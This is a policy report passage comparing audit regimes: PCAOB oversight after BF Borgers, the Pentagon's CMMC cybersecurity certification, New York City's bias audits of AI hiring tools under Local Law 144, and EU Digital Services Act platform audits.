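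Investors learned of this slowly. The 2021 inspection covered mostly 2020 accounts, and its report is dated December 2022. The figure of 147 audits was in the quality-control section, which the law kept secret for at least another year. Meanwhile, BF Borgers led the 2021 rankings for new SEC clients. In 2022 the PCAOB barred one of the firm's audit directors for two years, but in 2023 the firm ranked eighth in the country by number of listed clients (Beyoud, White and Iacone, 2024, *Accounting Firm For Trump Media Has Audit Deficiency History*).

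Canada's audit regulator, CPAB, moved faster. *Canadian Public Accountability Board and BF Borgers CPA PC* (2024) describes a 2023 inspection that found 19 significant problems across two of the firm's audits. In November 2023, CPAB barred BF Borgers from taking new Canadian clients and ordered it to appoint an independent monitor. The firm took on a new client anyway, and CPAB expelled it on 8 April 2024. Trump Media, then worth about $5 billion, had just said it would keep BF Borgers as its auditor, and it dismissed reports about the firm's record as partisan.

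On 3 May 2024 the SEC (2024) permanently suspended the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner. It found that the firm's staff had copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never happened. The firm's work appeared in more than 1,500 filings by 369 clients between January 2021 and June 2023, and at least three-quarters of those filings relied on work that broke the PCAOB's standards. The firm and its owner accepted the suspension and paid $14 million without admitting or denying the findings.

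The PCAOB's inspectors had therefore identified a very bad auditor about five years before anyone shut it down. A researcher told CUHK Business School that companies often keep a discredited auditor because a replacement needs time to learn the business. That may explain why old clients stayed, but not why so many new ones arrived. Some of the new clients presumably wanted a cheap signature, as many plants in Gujarat did, and a public record of deficient audits would not deter them.

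PCAOB disciplinary cases normally stay secret until they end, and an appeal to the SEC can suspend the penalty. PLI's *Auditor Fraud and the Related Client Impact* suggests that the structure of PCAOB enforcement may be why the SEC brought the BF Borgers case itself, as it did a similar case in 2009 against a firm with over 300 clients. If regulators had imposed and enforced a ban on new clients like the one Canada used after the 2019 inspection, BF Borgers would have stayed at about 80 clients during the investigation.

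### Firms too large to remove

BF Borgers's clients had to find new auditors, but most were small and other firms could take them on. The Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market by value. Closing one of these firms could leave companies worth perhaps a fifth of the market looking for an auditor at the same time.

Many of those companies would have little choice of auditor. Independence rules bar a firm from auditing a company that buys certain other services from it. Suppose a bank loses its auditor, and one of the remaining three firms designs its accounting software while another values its loans for the accounts. Only one large firm can take the audit immediately, and it can charge almost any fee. BDO and Grant Thornton would welcome the work, but in 2025 inspectors found deficiencies in their audits about four times as often as in the Big Four's.

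The collapse of Arthur Andersen had already reduced five large firms to four. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters, and prosecutors let it pay $456 million and avoid a trial, amid widespread concern that an indictment would destroy another large firm. Partners at a Big Four firm can reasonably expect any regulator to hesitate in the same way. In the auditor's inequality from the pollution example, that expectation lowers *L*, the auditor's loss if it is caught in a false pass, for the firms most investors depend on. An oversight board for AI auditors could face the same difficulty if only a few firms could do the work.

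A regulator can use smaller penalties, such as barring individual partners, installing a monitor or banning new clients for a year. Fines have to be large to matter, and the $50 million that KPMG paid over the stolen inspection plans was only about 0.5% of its annual American revenue. The PCAOB has never removed one of the Big Four, though it does remove other firms. *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the board revoked the registration of 97 firms at once in November 2026, the most in its history.

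### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July 2025, and the SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. The current chair, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026, and the newest member, Kyle Hauptman, joined in August (Hagy 2026, *PCAOB swears in new board member*). According to Kramer, the SEC has also sharply cut the PCAOB's budget and required substantial staff cuts. The PCAOB then planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

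Penalties have fallen too. The SEC and PCAOB imposed a combined $17.9 million in 2025, down 66% from 2024, according to *Auditor Enforcement Drops 33% in 2025 as SEC and PCAOB Leadership Shifts*, which summarizes a consultancy's count. The PCAOB imposed 98% of its 2025 total before Williams left. Enforcement often pauses when leaders change, so figures for 2026 will be more informative. In November the PCAOB divided its enforcement staff into five units, including one for the big international networks (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

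A new standard for audit firms' quality control, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026, a year later than first planned. The SEC approved final amendments in early November (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The version the PCAOB adopted in 2024 required firms to identify risks to audit quality and evaluate their controls every year. These requirements may help firms that want to improve. But the old standard already required a firm to take only the clients it could audit competently, and BF Borgers ignored it for years.

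Some Republicans want to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC. The House passed such a plan in 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it. Supporters can point out that the SEC already appoints the board, approves its budget and standards, and had to close BF Borgers itself. A single agency might avoid duplicated work and would answer more directly to elected officials. Companies would also stop paying the PCAOB's fee, though inspections would still need funding.

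Opponents of merging the PCAOB into the SEC worry about losing experienced inspectors and fee income that does not depend on Congress's annual budget. The merger could also end the published inspection reports. Kramer notes that, of American regulators with inspection powers, only the PCAOB must by law publish a report on every inspection. Congress could answer much of the objection by transferring that duty and the fee to the SEC along with the staff. If the merger dropped either the duty or the fee, investors would probably know less about their auditors than they do now.

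## Cybersecurity certification of defense contractors

Accountancy was already an established profession when Congress created an inspector for it. The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since 2025, had no comparable profession when it decided that outsiders should check its suppliers' cybersecurity, so it had to create both the assessors and the demand for them. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) took five years to reach its first contracts. In July 2026, the department suspended outside assessments, four months before they were due to become a widespread condition of new contracts.

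### When contractors graded themselves

The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies. Many of them hold "controlled unclassified information", such as technical data on weapons parts, which is not secret but would help an adversary. Since 2016 the Pentagon has required these companies to meet 110 security requirements written by the standards agency NIST. According to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the Pentagon relied on bidders to say that they met the requirements and verified only some of these claims.

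In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the department's inspector general to check whether contractors were protecting sensitive information. DoD OIG's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) reports deficient security controls at all nine contractors tested. Eight did too little to lock idle sessions or limit repeated password guesses. At least seven did not require multifactor authentication for all users, and six had left known vulnerabilities unfixed. An administrator at one company called multifactor authentication a financial hardship for small businesses, although the company's contract required it. The department's contracting offices had not checked these controls before awarding contracts, and they did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information.

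The inspector general examined only nine contractors and did not choose them at random. Even in a random sample, nine failures out of nine would be consistent with a true failure rate as low as 72%, though most contractors would still be failing requirements they had agreed to meet.

In 2020 the Department of Defense began to require contractors to report a cybersecurity score. Its own scoring manual, DoD (2020), rates confidence in a self-assessment as "Low" because the contractor produces the score. Eric Rockwell, who runs a firm that assesses contractors, told Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*, that "everybody was falsely reporting a perfect score". His firm sells the alternative to self-assessment, so he is probably exaggerating. The Cyber AB, the nonprofit that accredits the assessment firms and must meet the same requirements itself, offers more persuasive evidence. Its letter to the Pentagon,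 *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), admits that its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed. The Cyber AB blames a conflict of interest, because technical staff who report a flaw to their bosses may be reporting their own poor performance.

### Levels, licences and scores

CMMC added few new security requirements and was mainly meant to verify that contractors met the existing ones. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how the department designed the program's three levels.

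| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An outside firm every three years if the information is defense-related, otherwise the company |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 134 | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years |

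Companies at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. A company without the level a contract requires cannot win that contract, which may hurt a specialised supplier much more than a fine would.

The Cyber AB authorises the outside firms, but each firm must first pass a Level 2 assessment of its own network by the Pentagon's assessors. Individuals qualify first as certified professionals and then as certified assessors. To lead a team, an assessor needs five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or audit. The Cyber AB used to control the training and examinations through a subsidiary, but in December 2025 it announced their transfer to ISACA, a separate professional association.

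The programme's rules bar assessors from assessing a company they recently helped to prepare. But the contractor still picks its assessment firm from an online marketplace, negotiates the price and pays, as a supplier does for a SOC 2 report.

Scoring starts at 110. According to ITG, a consultancy, five points are deducted for each unmet critical requirement and three or one for each lesser one, so the lowest possible score is −203. A contractor that scores at least 88 can pass conditionally and has 180 days to fix what is missing, but with few exceptions it may postpone only one-point items. A company that misses 20 of these scores 90 and may pass conditionally, while a company whose only gap is that it doesn't require a second proof of identity at login scores 105 and fails. This design is sensible because an intruder needs only one serious gap.

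Nobody has published data on how often the assessors detect noncompliance. In an industry survey reported by MeriTalk, 63% of contractors that had undergone an outside assessment said they passed on the first attempt. Nearly all had paid for help preparing, so the assessors were apparently willing to fail a fair number of well-prepared clients. But the survey cannot show how many of the companies that passed should have failed.

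The department failed to run its process for authorising assessment firms effectively, according to the press release for DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third Party Organizations* (2025). ExecutiveGov reports that the auditors examined 11 of the 48 firms authorised by September 2023 and found that two had no signed agreement and code of professional conduct. Officials also failed to verify a required professional certification. The inspector general recommended that The Cyber AB check the certification of every firm's quality control lead within 30 days and suspend any firm whose lead lacked it.

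### Liability for a false score

A contractor that lies about its security also risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. An employee who knows of the lie can sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the proceeds. The Justice Department has applied the law to cybersecurity since 2021.

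In 2025 the contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle such a case. The company had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142, but the company did not correct the official record until June 2023, after the government had served a subpoena.

Suppose a contractor could save $300,000 by skipping security work and would pay $4.6 million if caught. Skipping the work saves money on average if the chance of getting caught is below about 6.5%. Whistleblowers raise that chance, and CMMC's annual affirmation makes a case easier to bring because it puts a specific claim on the record. The law also counts reckless disregard and deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so managers can't protect themselves by avoiding looking for problems.

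The Cyber AB argues that the threat of lawsuits existed for years and did not make contractors' self-assessments honest. The results in 2019 support this, although the Justice Department had not yet made cybersecurity a priority. Lawsuits also come late, and while a settlement returns money to the government, it cannot recover a stolen weapons design.

### The capacity arithmetic

Assessors became more numerous quickly once the final rules were in place.

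| Date | Authorised assessment firms | Certified assessors |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (GAO) | 92 | 633 |
| August 2026 (The Cyber AB) | Over 110 | Over 1,100 |

By August 2026 these firms had issued about 2,000 Level 2 certificates. In its 2024 rulemaking, the department estimated that about 77,000 companies would eventually need one, so fewer than 3% of them had one. The number was low partly because most contracts did not yet require a certificate. The number of assessments that 1,100 people could carry out is a better measure of capacity.

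The rules require at least three certified assessors on each job, so 1,100 assessors make about 367 teams. How fast a team works depends on the client, so the table uses two assumed speeds. It also shows the effect of The Cyber AB's proposal to lower the minimum to two assessors.

| Assessors per team | Assessments per team per year | Total per year | Years to certify the other 75,000 companies |
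|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 4,400 | 17 |
| 3 | 25 | 9,200 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 6,600 | 11 |
| 2 | 25 | 13,800 | 5.5 |

A certificate lasts three years, so keeping 77,000 companies certified would take about 25,700 assessments a year. Even at the fastest rate in the table, assessors would complete only about half that many, and only if they did no other work.

The Cyber AB says there would have been enough assessors by the end of 2028. The number of assessors grew by about 58 a month between December 2025 and August 2026. At that rate there would be about 2,700 at the end of 2028, and teams of three completing 25 assessments a year could do 22,500 annually, close to what the programme needs. But assessors would have certified only about 40,000 companies by then, roughly half the total. The forecast is therefore plausible for the yearly workload but not for clearing the backlog.

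Each assessor must also pass a government background investigation, which takes several months. The Cyber AB wants to replace it with a commercial check, because assessors see little sensitive information and the contractors' own staff handle such information without a government investigation. This seems to be a way to shorten the queue with little downside. Licensing more firms instead would risk making assessments more lenient, as competition did with New York's smog tests.

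Experts interviewed in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) wanted thousands of assessors to cut waits and fees. Neither GAO nor The Cyber AB gives a typical waiting time. GAO found that the department had no documented plan for a shortage. Officials considered a shortage outside their control and intended to waive the requirement where necessary, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme.

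### The suspension of July 2026

The first phase of CMMC, which requires only self-assessments, began on 10 November 2025. The second phase was due to introduce outside certificates a year later, but the department suspended it on 13 July 2026. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* quotes the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, on "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses. Officials may now specify only self-assessments in new contracts. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* adds that they must remove certificate requirements from existing ones.

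The 110 requirements and the False Claims Act still apply, and the Pentagon's own assessors still check selected contractors. Otherwise, the department has returned to the arrangement that its inspector general found inadequate in 2019. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported in August that self-assessed scores had reached a record high while contractors doubted the scores' accuracy.

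A task force reviewed the programme and asked for comments. Davies said in a September speech that it had received over 1,100 responses, and that more than half favoured the pause and some reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Many respondents would have had to pay for the assessments, so their support is unsurprising. In late October, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (Federal News Network, 2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps.

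The suspension may leave fewer assessors available if the department needs them again. Suppose a firm spends $400,000 to qualify and expects to carry out 100 assessments. It must earn $4,000 from each to recover the investment. If it thinks there is an even chance that the government will cancel the requirement before it does any, it should enter only if it can earn $8,000 from each. The Cyber AB says about 80% of assessment firms are small businesses and could not survive another long delay. Some contractors still want certificates, and BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* reports that firms are still carrying out assessments.

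### Cost, checklists and breaches

GAO cites official estimates that an assessment costs $4,042 to $117,768, depending on its type. Regulatory Oversight (2026) cites a much higher Small Business Administration figure of up to about $593,800 per small firm. Spread over three years, $117,768 is about $39,000 a year, or 4% of revenue for a company with $1 million in annual defense sales and 0.04% for one with $100 million. Some small suppliers would reasonably leave the market, and the Pentagon could lose its only source of some parts.

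The Cyber AB replies that most of the expense comes from meeting the 110 requirements, which contractors had already promised to do. If the $593,800 includes that work, much of it is the cost of meeting existing obligations. The department could fund that work through grants, or let small suppliers work inside a secure network run by the government or a larger contractor. Both options would cost public money, but they would reduce the burden without relying on unchecked scores.

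A second complaint is that the requirements go out of date. NIST published a new version in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the previous one, and GAO reports that updating the training and examinations could take up to a year after any change in the rules. Davies objects that an assessment describes a single moment and that CMMC ignores factory machinery. The Cyber AB concedes much of this. A certified company that significantly changes its network needs a complete new assessment, which discourages improvements, so The Cyber AB proposes checking only what has changed and monitoring the rest continuously. These are good reasons to change what assessors examine, but a contractor's self-assessment against the same requirements has the same faults.

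The Cyber AB's account of its own preparation also includes some compliance theater. It wrote risk assessments to match the wording that assessors looked for, and it considers much of the required paperwork excessive for its security value. Yet it rates multifactor authentication as the most useful control. At least seven of the nine contractors in the 2019 audit had failed to require it everywhere. An assessor who made contractors adopt it might improve security more than the rest of the required documentation does.

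Certified companies can still be breached, and there is not yet any evidence on whether they are breached less often. The count of 2,000 certificates measures only activity. Comparing breach reports would be misleading, because careful companies probably sought certificates first and companies with better monitoring discover more intrusions. The Pentagon could learn more by sending its own assessors, unannounced, to a random sample of certified contractors and a similar sample of self-assessed ones. Such backchecks, like those used in Gujarat, would show how often certificates are wrong. The Pentagon could also hire testers to attack both groups' networks to find out whether the certified ones are harder to break into.

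## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that screen job candidates with certain automated tools to have each tool tested every year for bias by race and sex. Enforcement began in July 2023. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) call it the first law to create a third-party audit regime for AI. Employers mostly decide for themselves whether they need an audit, whereas the Pentagon decides which of its contracts require a cybersecurity assessment.

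### Which tools the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to score, classify or make recommendations about job candidates, but only when an employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The law could cover a program that ranks résumés, but it does not cover spreadsheets or junk-mail filters.

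The City Council left the details to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which proposed two versions of its rules before adopting a third in April 2023. Under the final rules, software "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

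An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40%, an interview 35% and experience 25% needs an audit. If it raises the interview's weight to 40% and cuts experience to 20%, it no longer needs one, although it uses the same software and the score still decides between candidates who interview equally well.

Groves and colleagues attribute the narrow definition to industry lobbying and conclude that most companies considered their tools exempt. When the rule came out, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) noted that it appeared to let employers skip the audit outside the three listed uses. According to Mondaq's *NYC issues final regulations on automated employment decision tools law*, DCWP widened one part of the definition by dropping a condition that developers must have refined the software with training and testing data or a similar method. But the definition still covers only software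 in which a computer determines at least some of the inputs or their weights. Groves and colleagues point out that this excludes a model whose designer deliberately set discriminatory weights by hand.

Outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives the hiring software's score, so they cannot tell whether the law applies. Laws on AI developers instead use computing power and revenue to decide which companies are covered, and those measures are harder for a company to redefine.

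A covered employer must have had the tool audited within the past year and must publish on its website a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not offer one unless another law, such as a disability law, requires it.

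The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a year of use fined at the top rate would cost about $547,500.

The auditor cannot have helped to build or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The client still pays the auditor, however. The rule's definition of an independent auditor also requires no qualification, licence or experience, whereas the Pentagon does set such requirements for its assessors.

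### The impact ratio

The audit consists mainly of one calculation, which the auditor repeats for different groups of applicants:

**impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group**

If a tool selects 42 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 0.42/0.60, or 0.70. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a hiring procedure may discriminate, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has complied and may keep using the tool, though it may have given rejected candidates evidence for a discrimination claim under other laws.

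The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by each combination of the two. Some of these groups are very small. In the city's own worked example, the tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids such unstable figures but can leave the smallest groups with no figure.

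Some tools score candidates without selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so this comparison may miss disparities among the top scorers, who get the interviews. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio of the two shares is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

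Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, and this can make bias disappear from the results.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for the less-selected sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Pooled | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

Both employers could publish the ratio of 1.0, provided each had given the auditor whatever data it had from its own use of the tool. Allowing pooling makes sense because a small employer may have too few applicants to measure anything. But the rule does not require the auditor to report each employer's ratio as well, although an auditor with both sets of data could easily do so.

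### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

About five months after enforcement began, 155 students checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices, searching as a job seeker would. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, rates of about 5% and 3%.

Despite these low rates, Wright and colleagues warn against treating the other employers as violators. An employer with no published audit may not use such software, or may have concluded that its software falls outside the definition. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the audit where nobody could find it, or decided to hide a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 9% if 200 did.

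Hiding a bad result can make financial sense. A large company can afford the capped fines, while publishing the audit may help start a discrimination case, which can cost much more.

Published audits became only slightly more common. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* found results from five companies soon after the law took effect. By September 2024, a public tracker listed 25 companies, two of which had since taken their reports down, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). As the headline suggests, some employers responded to the law by using less of this software. If an employer stopped using a biased tool, that would be a success for the law, but to a researcher the employer would look the same as one that ignored the law.

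### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The city keeps no central list, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations, containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may not rank applicants, in which case the gap overstates how many audits are missing.

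The study identified 11 audit firms, three of which produced more than half of the reports. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced 20%, and BABL AI produced 16%.

Many of the audits lacked basic information.

| What was missing | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| The date the employer began using the tool, which the law requires | 86% |
| The race or sex of some applicants | 83% |
| The job for which the employer used the tool | 62% |
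| The auditor's name | 3.4% |

Missing data on race and sex can change an audit's result. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.90, and also assesses 40 people of unknown sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have selected 45 of 140 women, and the ratio would be 0.64. If the tool selected all 40, the ratio would be 1.21. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for every audit that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. That figure rests on the extreme assumption that all of these applicants belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

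About 16% of the reports used "test data", which the rule allows when there are too few real applicants. In some cases the auditor gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator. Random scores will be roughly equal across groups, however biased the tool is.

Audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to share the same underlying results. This may be legal, because employers are allowed to pool their data. But a candidate rejected by JetBlue cannot tell how much of the company's audit describes its own applicants.

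The audits did include unfavorable results. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of them. They also report that 96% of ratios were above 0.80 in a smaller sample collected by Wright and colleagues. The two findings are probably consistent, because the smaller sample had 386 ratios from 13 distinct reports, so the remaining 4% comes to about 15 ratios, or roughly one per report. The published audits probably make the industry look better than it is, since an employer with a very bad result has the most reason not to publish.

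Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Auditors said they struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who should count as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues identified four roles among people calling themselves auditors, each with its own services. In nine of the interviews, auditors described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address to satisfy clients. The law set no pass mark, so clients used the one they already knew. Some auditors with published reports declined to take part, so the interviews may have missed the least careful firms.

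### The Comptroller's review of the city

DCWP relied on complaints to find violations. On its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, it invites people to report an employer that skipped the audit, the summary or the notices. But rejected candidates rarely know that software was involved, especially if the employer never sent a notice.

The New York State Comptroller published an audit of DCWP's enforcement in December 2025. DCWP received two complaints about these tools during the audit period, July 2023 to June 2025, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The state's auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's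 *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and how companies posted the results. If all 17 were real and included the one DCWP found, DCWP detected about 6% of them. The state's auditors flagged them only as potential violations, so some may have innocent explanations.

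The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, compiled by academic researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so they were among the employers most visibly trying to comply. The comparison measures how well DCWP reads an audit, but it can't be used to estimate how many employers failed to get one.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Its reply is weak evidence that problems were rare, because it had found one problem where others found 17. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better records and more help from the city's technology office. However, it declined the recommended steps most likely to raise the detection rate, which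 were to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, and to fully investigate the potential violations that the state had found.

Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the commissioner of DCWP, told the City Council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She said that the previous city administration had given it no new resources for the law, and she promised to continue an "education-first" approach.

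Sources differ on how much more DCWP could have done. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's office considers proactive enforcement allowed but rarely used. DCWP had already checked 32 companies without waiting for complaints, so it can evidently read what employers publish, but it would need internal records to learn how an employer weighs a score.

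### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note, describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division at DCWP. It notes the commissioner's subpoena power and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

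DCWP has won large penalties under a different law. In one of its lawsuits over illegal fees charged to job seekers, a single employment agency was ordered to pay almost $2.3 million in penalties and over $979,600 in restitution. DCWP does not appear to have announced any penalty under Local Law 144 by mid-November 2026. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) warned employers not to assume that the lack of announced penalties meant they were safe, because DCWP could tighten enforcement quickly by following the Comptroller's advice.

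The City Council has mostly proposed gathering more information. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside DCWP that could receive complaints and recommend enforcement but could not impose fines itself. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, but does not provide for enforcing the audits.

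### Coverage, the metric or enforcement?

Two plausible causes could each explain why 391 employers produced only 18 audits, and they are hard to separate. The interviews by Groves and colleagues suggest that employers used the narrow definition to exempt themselves. Employers may also have expected no fine, which would have given them little reason to study the definition. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they finished their paper.

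DCWP could find out which cause matters more by picking 50 large employers at random, asking what hiring software they use, and checking their records to see how much weight the scores received. This would be a kind of backcheck on employers' own judgment that the law does not apply to them. If most had a covered tool and no audit, the city would need to fine them. If most used tools just outside the definition, the Council would have to change the law, because fines would achieve nothing.

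Employers' discretion to decide whether the law covers them does not explain the faults at the 32 companies that had published audits, since those companies were already acting as if it applied to them. Weak enforcement explains some of those faults, including the missing start dates, which an official could have spotted with a checklist.

But strict enforcement would not have fixed the metric. The rule permits pooled data, comparisons at the median and any amount of missing data on race and sex. Gerchick and colleagues conclude that only a small share of the problems they found came from breaking the rules. An employer could follow every rule and still publish an audit from which a candidate would learn almost nothing about that employer's hiring. This goes beyond the symbolic compliance Edelman found under civil rights law, because employers there had to invent the symbols themselves, while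 this rule supplies them.

The metric may also have reduced the number of audits. With no prospect of a fine, employers have little reason to publish their ratios. An employer with a ratio of 0.95 gains little from publishing it, because candidates rarely choose employers on this basis and no official rewards it, while an employer with a ratio of 0.60 takes on a legal risk.

Nobody has shown whether hiring in New York became more or less fair. Wright and colleagues argue that researchers cannot tell, because they do not know who uses these tools and have no consistent record from before the law.

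### The case for the law

Before Local Law 144, an employer could use hiring software for years without anyone outside the company seeing how it treated different groups. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission normally needed a complaint before it could see such figures. By November 2024, auditors had published results for tools from 22 vendors, many of them unflattering. Defenders can fairly say that the law created a market for bias audits and gave auditors a place to experiment.

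Defenders of the law can also say that critics found its flaws by reading documents it had made public. Gerchick and colleagues made ten recommendations based on what they learned, several of which would cost very little. Employers would send each audit to the enforcement agency, which would post it on a public page. Employers would also keep old audits online instead of overwriting them, identify the version of the tool, and publish the figures in a machine-readable format. A revised law with these changes would be much easier to enforce.

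A problem with this defence is that the market formed to supply a cheap calculation, so a careful auditor may lose business to one that only fills in the table. The audits could also become harder to improve later if the first auditors and their clients lobby to keep the simple calculation.

So far, other legislatures have not copied the audit. Connecticut's new law, which Cunningham and Witt describe as partly derived from New York's, will require notices from October 2027 but no bias audit. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions. It also requires them to tell employees when they use AI in these decisions. The state published draft rules for those notices, then postponed them.

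Connecticut's law gives employers a different reason to test their software, because courts may consider evidence of that testing in a discrimination case. An employer defending such a case wants an audit that can withstand questions from the other side's expert, which an audit based on random scores could not. But job seekers would see the results only if somebody sued.

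## Audits of large online platforms in Europe

Auditors under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) check some duties that come with no measure, whereas New York's bias auditors mostly carry out one prescribed calculation. The Act's heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates these services and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

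Article 34 requires each service to assess the "systemic risks" that its design or use creates, including the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health and children. Article 35 requires it to reduce those risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The Act does not say how much risk may remain. An auditor can check whether a service answers complaints, but has no agreed test of whether the service has done enough to protect an election.

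### The yearly cycle

The platform writes its own risk assessment, then chooses and pays an outside auditor. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the auditor must judge at least once a year whether the platform has met each of its duties. The platform also vets the auditor. EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* explains that the Commission's rules on audit method, in force since 2024, set out how the platform should verify the auditor's competence and independence.

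*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the audit must give "a reasonable level of assurance". This is the higher of the two levels that accountants offer. For each duty, the auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" (the platform complies but should improve something) or "negative". Any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations and a timetable. An auditor who cannot reach an opinion must explain why.

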